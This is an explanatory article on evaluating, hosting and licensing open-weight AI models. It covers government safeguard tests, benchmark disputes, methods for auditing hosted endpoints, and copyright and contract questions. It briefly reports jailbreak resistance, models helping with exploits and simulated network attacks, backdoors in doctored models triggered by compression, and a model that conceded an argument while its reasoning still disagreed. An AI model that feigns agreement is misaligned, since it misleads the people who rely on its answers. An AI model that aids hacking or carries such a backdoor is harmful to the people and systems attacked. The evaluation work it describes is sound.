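| GLM-5.2 | 2026 | Mixed results on safeguards |
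| Kimi K3, with the UK's AI Security Institute | 2026 | The strongest open-weight model at hacking, but well behind the best American ones |

For the first evaluation, CAISI compared the three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the testers ran the weights themselves instead of using the developer's API. They could have done this only for the models whose weights they could get. The widest gaps were in software engineering and cybersecurity.

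In NIST's announcement of CAISI's findings, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI belongs to his department, which promotes American companies, so it isn't surprising that some developers distrust its findings.

Part of this criticism doesn't apply to the DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation, because CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks in advance and so couldn't drop the ones on which the Chinese model did well. V4 looked roughly level with the best American models on the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen to report, but did worse on several that weren't in DeepSeek's report, including a set of hacking challenges and PortBench, a software engineering test that CAISI keeps private.

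CAISI estimated an overall lag of about eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. That is twice Epoch AI's average for the best open-weight models, but both figures could be right because they come from different tests. CAISI also found that V4 was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks, which is some evidence that the agency wasn't only trying to discredit Chinese models.

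Critics on the forum Hacker News objected to the use of private benchmarks, and some called the evaluation "a hit piece", according to Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026). Outsiders can't check a private test, so they have to trust that CAISI wrote fair questions. But a public test has a worse problem, because the developer may have trained on it. Doolpa also reports that V4's 32% on the hacking challenges was an estimate from a subset of the 285 tasks, so it deserves less weight than the other scores.

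CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model helped develop software exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models, but it seemed better than other Chinese open-weight models at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). These results apply to the model as its developer released it, before anyone removes the safeguards.

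The Kimi K3 evaluation focused on hacking. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, Carnegie Mellon University's test of exploit development, a result CAISI reported as preliminary. The institutes also had models attack a simulated company network. TechInformed reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, and that the later steps are harder. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended companies by itself if someone directed it and gave it access to the network. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3's safeguards did not hinder the attacks.

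Some users think tests like ExploitBench underestimate K3, because it needs unusually many tokens to do its best work and a standard set-up may cut it off. This is easier to check with an open-weight model than a closed one, because anyone who doubts the score can run K3 with a larger token budget and publish the result.

### Companies and volunteers

Private security firms also test open weights. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes three sets of tests that Irregular ran on its own copy of K3, from short technical tasks to searching for flaws in real software. Irregular didn't need Moonshot AI's permission for this. In the tests, K3 was good at turning partial access into a complete attack by adapting publicly known techniques.

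Independent index makers run many models through the same tests and combine each model's results into a score. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of its Intelligence Index, which has nine tests. Tests with private questions or answers now make up 60% of the score. Under the new version, the gap between the best open-weight model and the best closed one grew from 3 points to 12. Private questions are probably part of the reason, but the new version also has more difficult science tests, on which open-weight models did especially badly.

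Volunteers do much of the remaining evaluation. On the Hugging Face discussion page for GLM-5.3, one user reported that the model solved 12 of 77 tasks on a test of long jobs, and others added results for Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. Another asked which agent the developer had used for one of its own scores, which matters because better software around a model can raise the model's score. Volunteers' posts vary in quality, and some are complaints ("Safety Maxxed to oblivion"), but they cover faults that no benchmark tests for. For example, one user described the model giving in during an argument while its reasoning showed that it still disagreed.

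### Ergo against Kimi K3.1 Pro

When Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026, it reported a score of 65.4 on its private test, against 58.6 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kimi scores higher on Artificial Analysis's index. Cornelißen reports 47 for Kimi, citing The Register, and 38 for Ergo.

Amazon's figures come from AI SWE, one of three parts of an internal benchmark called FMR-Bench. The tasks are drawn from Amazon's own businesses, from retail to chip design, and the score is the percentage of tasks the model solves on the first attempt. Amazon kept the tasks out of Ergo's training data and considers them the most objective measure of how well the model will do on customers' problems. Ergo beat Kimi on all three parts.

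This is a real test, but Amazon wrote the tasks, ran the models and published the results on the day it launched the product. Keeping the tasks out of the training data doesn't remove every advantage, because Ergo's engineers probably know a lot about the kind of software Amazon writes and may have trained the model on similar problems. Nobody outside the company can repeat the test, although under Amazon's cloud terms, customers who benchmark its services must make their own tests repeatable. Cornelißen points out that Amazon also left DeepSeek out of the comparison.

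Amazon did publish the results of nine public tests in the same table, and Kimi wins eight of them:

| Test | What it covers | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE (private) | Amazon's software tasks | 65.4 | 58.6 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (private) | Very long tasks | 20.5 | 13.1 |
| Code Quality (private) | Quality of the code | 32.1 | 28.1 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Coding | 31.5 | 29.3 |
| DeepSWE | Coding | 74.2 | 77.9 |
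| ProgramBench | Coding | 23.5 | 24.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line work | 46.2 | 63.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | Scientific research tasks | 21.3 | 35.7 |
| FrontierML | Machine learning | 24.5 | 29.6 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Office automation | 70.0 | 73.3 |
| GDPval-AA 1.0 | Professional work | 86.2 | 89.0 |
| Briefcase-AA 1.1 (Elo rating) | Professional work | 1615 | 1672 |

The Artificial Analysis index is much broader. It weights coding, science, office work, and general knowledge and reasoning equally, so a model built for software engineering can perform at its best on only a quarter of the test. The two Terminal-Bench tests count for 10% and 15% of the index. If Artificial Analysis got the same results as Amazon on those two tests, they would account for almost 4 of the 9 points between the models.

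The index's scores don't always match Amazon's, even on the same test. Artificial Analysis gave Kimi 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the best result of any model, open or closed, while Amazon measured 63.3%. The two may have used different agents or settings. Kimi also doesn't lead every test on the index. On FrontierCode 2.0, a private coding test of whether a project's maintainer would accept the model's changes, the best open-weight model in October was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with 28%.

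The private tests may be a better guide to quality. On the public DeepSWE test, Kimi and Ergo both beat Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest closed models. On Amazon's private AI SWE test, Opus 5.5 scored 85.3, far ahead of both. CAISI saw the same pattern with DeepSeek V4. Developers may train on problems that resemble the public tests, or choose to report tests on which their models do well. Either way, a buyer should discount a public score more heavily when the developer reports it.

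The version of the index matters as well. Kimi scored 55 on version 4.3.2, according to Artificial Analysis's page for the model, and 46 when version 5 came out a few weeks later, though the model hadn't got any worse. Someone who compared the 55 with Ergo's version 5 score of 38 would see a gap of 17 points instead of 8.

A third ranking, the Agent Arena Index, compares the two models on agent tasks. Ergo scored 1,108 and came fourth among open-weight models, only four points ahead of Inkling 2 Small from Thinking Machines Lab, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026). Inkling was better at general chat.

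Ergo could be the better choice for a company that writes software like Amazon's, especially since Amazon found it 50% faster than Kimi and about 10% cheaper per task. Kimi is probably the better starting point for a company that wants one model for research, office work and coding. Either company would learn more from a trial on its own work. But if Ergo's licence had a DeWitt clause, Amazon could have refused consent to publish the 38, and buyers would have had little to compare with Amazon's launch announcement.

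## Does a benchmark of the weights describe the service a customer buys?

A model's published score comes from running its weights in one particular way. A customer who buys access from a host should get the same weights, but the host chooses its own hardware, software and settings, which can change the answers enough to matter.

Some scores were never measured on the public weights. According to SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3*, Artificial Analysis had scored GLM-5.3 by 18 August 2026, while Z.ai was still withholding the weights, so the score presumably came from Z.ai's own API.

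### Why two hosts of the same weights differ

A host can save money by storing each parameter with fewer bits, which is called quantization. Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits per parameter. At four bits, the model needs about a quarter of the memory and fits on fewer chips, but its parameters are less precise, so some answers change. How much a host has compressed a model depends on the precision at which the developer published it. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, lists the Kimi K3 download at 1.56 terabytes for 2.8 trillion parameters, or about four and a half bits each. A host that serves K3 at four bits is therefore running it roughly as Moonshot AI published it, but serving Llama 3.1 at four bits compresses it heavily.

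Long inputs also take up memory, so a host may shorten the context, the amount of text the model can handle at once. An insurer that sends a 300-page claim file to such a host may get an error or have part of the file cut off.

A host has to format each conversation the way the developer did in training, using a chat template that adds markers to show who is speaking. When the model's output includes a request to use a tool, such as a search engine, a program called a parser has to find the request and pass it on. Mistakes in the template or the parser can make a model seem worse than it is.

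vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a debugging account from the project behind a widely used program for running models, describes a severe case. An engineer sent 4,000 test requests to Kimi K2 on vLLM and got 218 valid tool calls, where Moonshot AI's API had produced 1,286. There were three causes:

- vLLM dropped a setting that adds the marker opening the model's turn, so the model carried on the user's text instead of replying.
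- vLLM converted empty messages into a list, which the template pasted into the prompt as raw code.
- The parser threw away any tool call whose label didn't have exactly the expected form.

Moonshot AI corrected its template and the count rose to 1,007, with the same weights throughout.

Hosts also choose default settings, such as the temperature (how random the choice of each token is), penalties for repetition and how long a reasoning model may think. Some add hidden instructions ahead of the customer's. Even with identical settings, two serving programs do the arithmetic slightly differently, which can change a token early in an answer and then everything after it.

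A dishonest host could also answer some requests with a cheaper model and bill for the advertised one.

### Testing an endpoint

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed a statistical test of whether an endpoint, meaning one host's version of one model, behaves like the published weights. Suppose Marlow, the invented insurer's software arm, buys access to the Heron model from the hosting start-up Tern. Marlow also rents a server for an afternoon and runs the weights it downloaded from Heron's developer. The test then has four steps:

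1. Marlow writes 25 prompts and collects ten answers to each from Tern and ten from its own copy, with the same settings and a limit of 50 tokens.
2. It compares answers to the same prompt two at a time and counts the positions where both have the same token. Say that two answers from its own copy match at 14 positions on average, two from Tern at 15, and one of each at 11.
3. It adds the first two averages and subtracts twice the third, which gives 14 + 15 − 22 = 7. If both sources behaved alike, the three averages would be about equal and the result would be close to zero. Statisticians call this measure the maximum mean discrepancy.
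4. It mixes up the labels showing which answers came from Tern, calculates the result again, and repeats this 1,000 times. If only three of the shuffles give 7 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation and Tern fails.

In simulations with these sample sizes, Gao and colleagues' test had a median 77% chance of detecting a compressed or watermarked model. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, but the researchers considered both acceptable.

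They then tested 31 endpoints from nine companies, all serving Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and found that 11 differed from Meta's weights. Perplexity failed every test and Amazon Bedrock failed several. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Only two of the nine hosts had disclosed any changes that could affect outputs. Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together and states that no host saw the results before publication. The code and data are public, so others can check the results. The hosts have probably changed their systems many times since then, so the results are no guide to choosing one today.

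### What a pass or a fail shows

If Tern fails, Marlow knows that Tern's answers differ from those of the reference weights under the settings Marlow used, but not why they differ or whether they are worse. On a coding test, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between an endpoint's distance from the reference and the gap in accuracy. *DiFR* (2025) compared five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B with a 16-bit reference copy on 2,000 prompts and found that three of them (Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra) were noticeably further from the reference than the others. The paper treats this as evidence of a different specification, which could mean heavy compression or just a different chat template.

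Marlow can narrow down the cause by changing its own copy of Heron. If a four-bit version matches Tern's answers, Tern is probably serving four-bit weights. If the copy matches Tern's answers once Marlow adds a standard system prompt, the difference may be harmless. Marlow should give Tern a chance to explain before accusing it of anything.

If Tern passes, the test has found no difference on 25 short prompts that afternoon, but it hasn't covered long documents or tool calls. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which ran the same test on unofficial resellers of closed models such as GPT-5, warns against treating a pass as proof that a host serves the model faithfully. A host that recognises test prompts could also send only those to the real model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) makes test prompts harder to recognise by asking ordinary questions once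 each, so real claims letters, with the names removed, would be good prompts for Marlow.

A host that cheats on only some requests is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, considers a host that sends one request in ten to a cheaper model. An auditor has to tolerate some variation because honest hosts differ in their settings. With that allowance, adapted versions of the two older tests never detected the substitution with 200 requests.

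Their own test uses the weights to measure how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. It adjusts the temperature for the whole batch to allow for most honest differences, then counts the answers that are still very surprising. The researchers tried it on 26 ordinary endpoints serving Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B or Google's Gemma 4 31B, and it wrongly flagged each one at most 7% of the time. With 200 requests, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting the one-in-ten cheat in 13 of 16 set-ups. But it almost never detected the previous Qwen release served from Alibaba's own platform under default settings.

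The developer's own endpoint for one of these models passed the test only because the researchers had allowed for repetition penalties.

These audits require the weights, so customers of closed models can't run them. The auditor must also be able to run the model, and few buyers could set up their own copy of K3. The rest can compare an endpoint's current answers with last month's, which shows whether the service has changed but not whether it was right to begin with. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, propose using cryptographic methods to verify the host's computation on a small share of requests, and report that this slows the service by under 1%. This could work well, but a host with something to hide has little reason to adopt it.

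### How far the score moves

For most buyers, the size of the effect on quality matters more than whether two sets of answers are statistically identical. In August 2025 Artificial Analysis ran the same competition maths test on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at different hosts. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) lists scores of 93.3% for six hosts, 83.3% for Amazon, 80% for Azure and 36.7% for CompactifAI, which sells heavily compressed models. Azure had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored the customer's choice of reasoning effort and always used medium. Azure fixed this within days, and its score rose to 93.3%.

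Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, isolated the effect of the serving program. They ran five open-weight models on five programs and a reference implementation, with the same weights, precision, prompts, settings and type of chip, and gave each combination four tests. The largest gap between the best and worst programs' scores was 16.6 points, for a small DeepSeek reasoning model on school maths problems, but the median gap across the 20 pairs of model and test was about 3 points. Ollama, a program popular for running models on personal computers, scored lowest in the three cases with the widest gaps.

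A 3-point gap between programs is harmless when one model is far better than another, and the programs almost always ranked the models in the same order. But on a set of graduate-level science questions, switching programs reversed the order of two closely matched models. Neighbouring models on leaderboards are often less than 3 points apart.

*What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (2026) breaks down the variation in scores when one model runs on different programs. About 40% came from the programs themselves, 20% from randomness in the answers and 40% from each program's default settings. A buyer can therefore remove much of the variation by setting every option explicitly.

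Evaluators rarely publish enough detail for anyone to correct for this. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that among papers that ran models locally and released no code, only about 36% named the program they used. In tests of agents, a host may also reject a request over its format before it reaches the model. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) points out that such a rejection isn't direct evidence of what the model can do, though a careless evaluator would record it as the model's failure. The customer's request still fails, whether the host or the model is at fault.

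### When the developer checks the hosts

Moonshot AI has gone further than most developers in checking hosts. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the results with its own API. It counts how many tool calls are valid, and how closely the host agrees with the API about when to call a tool. These are some of the results for the September 2025 version of Kimi K2, from a test on 15 November 2025:

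| Host | Tool calls | Valid | Agreement with Moonshot AI's API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100% | Reference |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 100% | 80% or more |
| Together | 1,266 | 72% | 80% or more |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 69.5% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84.5% | 50.6% |

Moonshot AI considers agreement above 80% acceptable, which is reasonable because repeated runs of its own API averaged only 84%. But a host that passes can still be a poor choice. More than a quarter of Together's calls were malformed, which would break many applications. Groq's calls were all valid, although it fell short on agreement.

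Four commercial hosts and two free serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, all produced between 72% and 76% valid tool calls, so the hosts were probably running free software with few changes. Moonshot AI's API reached 100% with help from a component called the "Enforcer", which stops the model from calling tools that the customer hasn't offered. The Enforcer isn't part of the weights, and vLLM had no equivalent when a vLLM engineer investigated. Moonshot AI was therefore comparing the hosts with a service that included more than it had released, and a benchmark of its API would overstate the performance of the downloadable weights.

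Moonshot AI introduced a wider set of checks with Kimi K2.6. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes six, including image reading, long maths problems that expose compression errors, and a coding test that the company hasn't released. The full set takes about 15 hours on two eight-chip servers. Moonshot AI also gives hosts early access to new models, works with the makers of serving programs to fix faults, and plans a public leaderboard.

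This kind of certification is useful because the developer knows how the model should behave and can run a reference copy that most customers couldn't afford. It can also correct its own mistakes, as it did with the K2 template. But Moonshot AI also sells access to the same models, so it gains when its competitors fail. Its newsletter *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* announces new test results and, a few lines later, promotes the official API as a "major performance boost".

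Moonshot AI also has a reason to be lenient when it certifies inference partners for Kimi K3, because certifying a paying partner brings in money. The K3 licence sets no standard for its "certified inference partners". Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* (roughly, "Kimi asks Microsoft, Amazon and Google for a 30% cut") reported that Moonshot was asking large clouds for up to 30% of their K3 revenue. 吕 (2026), in *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地*, reported on 21 September that a revenue-sharing arrangement with Amazon had taken effect.

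Nothing in the published results suggests that Moonshot AI has cheated, and several competing hosts got perfect marks for valid calls. The best protection against a biased certifier is that half of the test requests are public and anyone can run the comparison with EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*. A pass is stronger evidence when the host competes with the developer and pays it nothing than when the host shares revenue with it.

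### What a buyer should ask for

Price doesn't help much in choosing a host. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied hosted open-weight models in the last quarter of 2025 using data from AI Ping, their own company's service. They found that list prices varied less than speed, context length, supported request formats and error handling. A buyer has to ask about these directly:

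- **Version.** Which exact release is the host running, and how much notice will it give before changing it? Fireworks (2026) announces in advance when it will retire a model from its shared service, but recommends a dedicated deployment to customers who need a stable version for a long time.
- **Precision.** How many bits does the host use per parameter, and how many did the developer publish?
- **Settings.** What are the limits on input and output, the default temperature, penalties and reasoning effort, and does the host add its own instructions? Moonshot AI got its published K3 scores at maximum reasoning effort and a temperature of 1.0, so a customer on a lower setting shouldn't expect to match them.
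- **Repeated tests.** May the customer test the service at any time, and will the host investigate if the results change?

The buyer should test the service on its own kind of work before signing, then repeat the test about once a month. This isn't expensive, since the API charges for a 200-request audit with *API-TAIL* came to less than 16 cents. A customer who buys through a gateway should also specify a single host, because the gateway may otherwise send requests to different companies on different days.

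### Derivative models

A derivative model needs its own evaluation even if the host runs it perfectly. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on computer code, then had it continue Wikipedia paragraphs, an unrelated task. After a single pass through the training data, their test distinguished the fine-tuned model from the original more than half the time.

Safety behaviour can also change unintentionally, since even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. The small firm that made Heron-Claims therefore can't rely on Heron's safety results. Its version may write better insurance letters but also be more willing to help someone forge a medical report.

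Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology, chemistry and hacking, and tested it separately. The copy stayed below the level OpenAI calls "High" capability. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst that others could do with a model, but it does not replace testing the versions they actually make.

Compression can also break a model or change its behaviour. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) examines compressed copies on public hubs that don't work at all, and cites research in which compressing a doctored model triggered malicious behaviour. The serving program can affect safety too. When Pape and colleagues ran jailbreak prompts against the small DeepSeek model, its vulnerability varied by 8.9 percentage points depending on which program served it.

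The equality test is of little use for Heron-Claims because a fine-tuned model is supposed to differ from the original. The firm should instead run the same quality and refusal tests on both models, using the program and precision that customers will get, and look into every result where Heron-Claims does worse. If the host later compresses the model or switches programs, someone has to run the tests again.

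## Do licence terms hold once a model is copied, modified and redeployed?

Anyone who uploads a fine-tuned model to a model hub chooses its licence label, and the next user usually sees only that label. The original developer's terms often disappear after a model has been modified and re-uploaded once or twice. No court seems to have ruled on whether the developer could still enforce those terms against anyone who later receives the model.

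### How terms get lost

Even the licence terms that are easiest to meet get lost when models are passed on. MIT and Apache 2.0 ask people who redistribute a model to include the licence text and keep its notices. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked whether the files on the hubs let people do this. From the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025, they kept those with at least one like, traced them back to their base models and declared training datasets, and searched GitHub for programs that load them. This produced 124,278 chains from dataset to model to application, covering 6,664 different models.

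The licence check was limited to the 28,724 chains in which all three items carried a permissive label (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD). Software searched each item's files for the full licence text and a notice naming a copyright holder.

| Items labelled permissive | Number | Full licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
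| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

Big companies did no better. Of 462 datasets and models from the 15 most-followed verified organisations, seven had both. This is probably because Hugging Face takes the licence from a field at the top of the model's description page, and most uploaders fill in only that field. On GitHub, programmers are used to adding a separate licence file.

Applications rarely keep a model's copyright notice, even when the model includes one. Jewitt and colleagues found that applications had kept the notice in only 121 of the 2,104 cases where they used a properly documented model.

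The researchers warn that a user without the licence text may have no permission, because the text is what grants it. This seems too gloomy for ordinary cases. A developer who picked "MIT" from a menu would have trouble persuading a judge that they hadn't meant to grant the MIT permissions. The gap is a bigger problem for companies that want to comply. They can easily find the standard Apache text, but they can't guess who holds the copyright in a model like Google's BERT, whose files include the licence but don't name the owner. The sample also covers only models with a traceable history, and just 7% of models on the hub declare their training data.

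A licence change is more serious when it replaces restrictive terms with permissive ones. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compared 320,065 pairs of a model and its direct derivative, and found that the licences differed in 15% of them, mostly because the derivative had looser terms. Changes from Google's old Gemma terms, for example, were most often to Apache or MIT. The Gemma terms banned certain uses and required anyone who shared a derivative to pass the agreement on, so the new label hid both requirements from the next user. People may license their own additions as they like, but they can't relax Google's terms.

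Many uploaders choose no label. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, studied 317,133 language models and found that more than half of the entries for licence and method of modification were blank. They trained a program to predict the missing entries from each model's configuration file and tags. This more than doubled the number of licence chains they could trace, from 60,965 to 131,356. The share of licence patterns with a conflict barely moved, from 34.8% to 36.8%, so the unlabelled models are probably about as bad as the labelled ones. In the most common conflict, a non-commercial model had a descendant that allowed commercial use. (A predicted label is useful for counting, but it gives nobody permission to do anything.)

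Even a careful reader can miss a licence restriction if a modified model's description page omits it. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examines a Central Kurdish speech model built from the weights of F5-TTS, a text-to-speech model with non-commercial terms. The Kurdish model's page doesn't mention those terms. A company that wanted to use the model to read bus timetables aloud would have to look up F5-TTS separately to learn that it needed permission.

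Licence terms seem to hold least well when models are built into applications. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) linked popular models to about 140,000 GitHub projects and judged that 35.5% of the links broke the model's licence, though this figure needs careful interpretation. Where the model had a custom AI licence, only 0.4% of the linked projects carried a licence of that kind.

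The same links give a violation rate of 3.2% under the European Commission's licence-compatibility rules and 1.1% under an earlier academic set. The newer rules are stricter because they include a common requirement in AI licences that applications pass on the original terms. But a project that releases its own code under MIT and downloads Llama from Meta's page at runtime hasn't relicensed Llama, and its users still get the weights on Meta's terms. The 35.5% is probably a better measure of how many projects fail to warn their users than of how many break a licence. The researchers estimate that 86.4% of these conflicts would go away if the project chose a different licence.

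### Can a developer add a use policy to an Apache licence?

Some developers want to give a model away but still forbid certain uses. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. It found that 85% stated a licence, but only 21.2% came with an acceptable use policy. Standard permissive licences covered 61.4%, and Apache 2.0 alone covered 223 models. Licences were less common across the hub as a whole, where *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) found them on only about 650,000 of 1.7 million model pages.

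Qwen models made up 19.2% of the 500. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but Chae and colleagues didn't count it because neither the model pages nor the licences mention it. They argue that such a policy has little legal force anyway when the licence is Apache 2.0. Apache gives everyone broad rights to use, change and share the work, and its conditions for sharing don't restrict what the work is used for. A separate list of forbidden uses therefore contradicts a permission the developer has already given, and the permission takes precedence.

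This seems right, although the paper wrongly cites section 9 of Apache 2.0 as showing that users needn't accept anything. That section is about warranties that people may offer when they redistribute the work. The argument doesn't need that section, because no part of the licence makes the permission depend on agreeing to another document. A company that downloads Qwen3.8-27B and runs it on its own servers can probably disregard a policy on Alibaba's website, but if it uses Alibaba's API, it has agreed to the terms that come with its account.

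A developer could require people to accept an extra agreement before downloading a model. The agreement would bind those people, but anyone who got the model from them under the Apache licence would not have agreed to it.

The Apache licence lets people who modify a model add terms to their modified version, so MiniMax could build Music 3 from an Apache-licensed Qwen model and require large companies to ask permission. A single download can therefore come with two sets of terms. DeepSeek's small distilled models, for example, have an MIT label but are also subject to the licences of the models DeepSeek built them from.

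Chae and colleagues propose rewriting the Apache licence for models and making the use policy part of it. That would remove the contradiction between the two, but the result would no longer be open source. The change also wouldn't help much if the developer has no rights in the weights to license.

### Copyright in the weights

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, the most influential case against these licences, Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue that developers probably don't own a copyright in their weights under American law. This matters because copyright binds everyone who copies a work, while a contract binds only the people who agreed to it.

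Henderson and Lemley's first reason is that copyright needs a human author. The US Copyright Office refuses to register material that a machine produced without enough human control. It compares writing a prompt to giving instructions to a commissioned artist, who then does the creative work. Henderson and Lemley think training is similar, because people choose the data and the method but an automatic process sets the model's billions of weights. Courts have since upheld the Office's refusal to register works made solely by machines, and by March 2026 the Supreme Court had declined to hear a challenge, according to *Artificial intelligence and copyright*.

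The second reason is that copyright doesn't protect procedures, systems or methods of operation, and weights are instructions for turning an input into an output. McCabe (2026) agrees in *Shadow Derivatives* that weights are functional and so fall outside copyright's rules on derivative works, but adds that companies have still gained exclusive control over what their models have learned.

One argument for copyright in model weights is that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros of a compiled program, although hardly anyone can read it. A person who downloads a model also copies all of it, not just a functional part. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, and weights aren't. This is convincing for a model trained on a filtered copy of the web. It is less convincing for a small model whose makers wrote or hand-picked every training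 example, since American copyright law requires very little creativity. Even then, the copyright might cover only the collection of examples.

Developers have two other arguments, both weak. They own the code that runs the model, but other programs such as vLLM can run the same weights. They could also claim that the weights contain copies of their own texts, but they would then have to argue that models store their training data, which is what authors and musicians are claiming in lawsuits against AI companies.

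European courts disagree about whether a model's weights can be a copy of the works used to train it. In a case against OpenAI, a Munich court held that song lyrics were embedded in the model itself. This contradicts the British position, according to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*. In the British case, which Carpmaels' *Getty v Stability AI* (2026) analyses, the High Court decided that an image model's weights were not an "infringing copy" of the photographs used in training. A Munich court issued a further preliminary ruling on 31 July 2026, in a case over the music generator Suno, according to *Can Model Weights Become Infringing Copies?* (2026).

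These cases concern other people's works inside the weights, so they don't decide whether a developer owns the weights. They matter to anyone who redistributes a model. If a model contains a song, a German company that offers the model for download may be infringing the songwriter's copyright, and the developer's MIT licence is no defence.

If a court did find copyright in weights, the consequence of breaking a licence term would still depend on its wording. American courts distinguish conditions, which limit the permission, from covenants, which are promises. Breaking a condition is copyright infringement, while breaking a covenant is only a breach of contract. Courts have enforced open-source conditions on ordinary software this way, for example in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008).

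Jewitt and colleagues rely on that case when they warn that missing notices expose companies to lawsuits. But the warning can't hold for weights if Henderson and Lemley are right that nobody owns a copyright in a model, because a company that drops the notice then hasn't infringed anything.

### Contracts and who they reach

If copyright doesn't protect a model's weights, its developer would have to rely on contract law to enforce the licence. American courts usually require only a clear notice and a link to the terms. Meta and Stability AI, which makes the Stable Diffusion image models, require people to click to accept an agreement before downloading from their official pages. Courts are more sceptical of terms that users could find only through a link at the bottom of a page.

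The main weakness of a contract is that it binds only the people who made it. Suppose Alder, the invented developer, releases Heron under a research-only licence that everyone must click to accept. The small firm accepts, fine-tunes Heron on insurance letters and uploads the result as Heron-Claims with an Apache 2.0 label. Tern downloads Heron-Claims and sells access to it, and Marlow uses Tern's service in its claims tool.

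| Party | If copyright covers the weights | If Alder has only a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Small firm | Infringement and breach of contract | Breach of contract |
| Tern | Infringement, even if it believed the label | Probably no claim |
| Marlow | Probably no claim, as it never copied the weights | No claim |

If Alder has only a contract, it can sue the party with the least money but not the one earning money from its model. Alder might have a claim against Tern if Tern had persuaded the small firm to breach the contract, but not if Tern simply trusted the label.

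American copyright law might prevent enforcement of the licence even against the small firm. It overrides state laws that create rights equivalent to copyright, and contract law is state law. Courts disagree about when this overrides a contract. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a buyer broke a non-commercial term on a database of telephone listings, which copyright didn't protect. The appeals court enforced the term, reasoning that a contract between two parties isn't equivalent to copyright. Many courts follow this decision.

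The appeals court in New York reached the opposite conclusion in 2022. The website Genius accused Google of breaching its terms of use by copying its transcriptions of song lyrics. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court threw out the claim because it was equivalent to a copyright claim. In 2024 a federal judge in California, William Alsup, rejected X's attempt to use its terms against a company that collected public posts. In his view, X was using terms it imposed on hundreds of millions of people to build a private copyright system.

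Henderson and Lemley use these cases to work out which licence terms are most likely to hold up in court. Bans on training competing models are the least likely, because they closely resemble the terms Genius tried to enforce and because judges dislike contracts that forbid competition. Non-commercial terms fall in the middle, since *ProCD* supports them and the New York decision doesn't. Bans on harmful uses, such as impersonating someone, have the best chance of the three because they restrict what people do with the model rather than copying. A promise to pay usually holds up as well.

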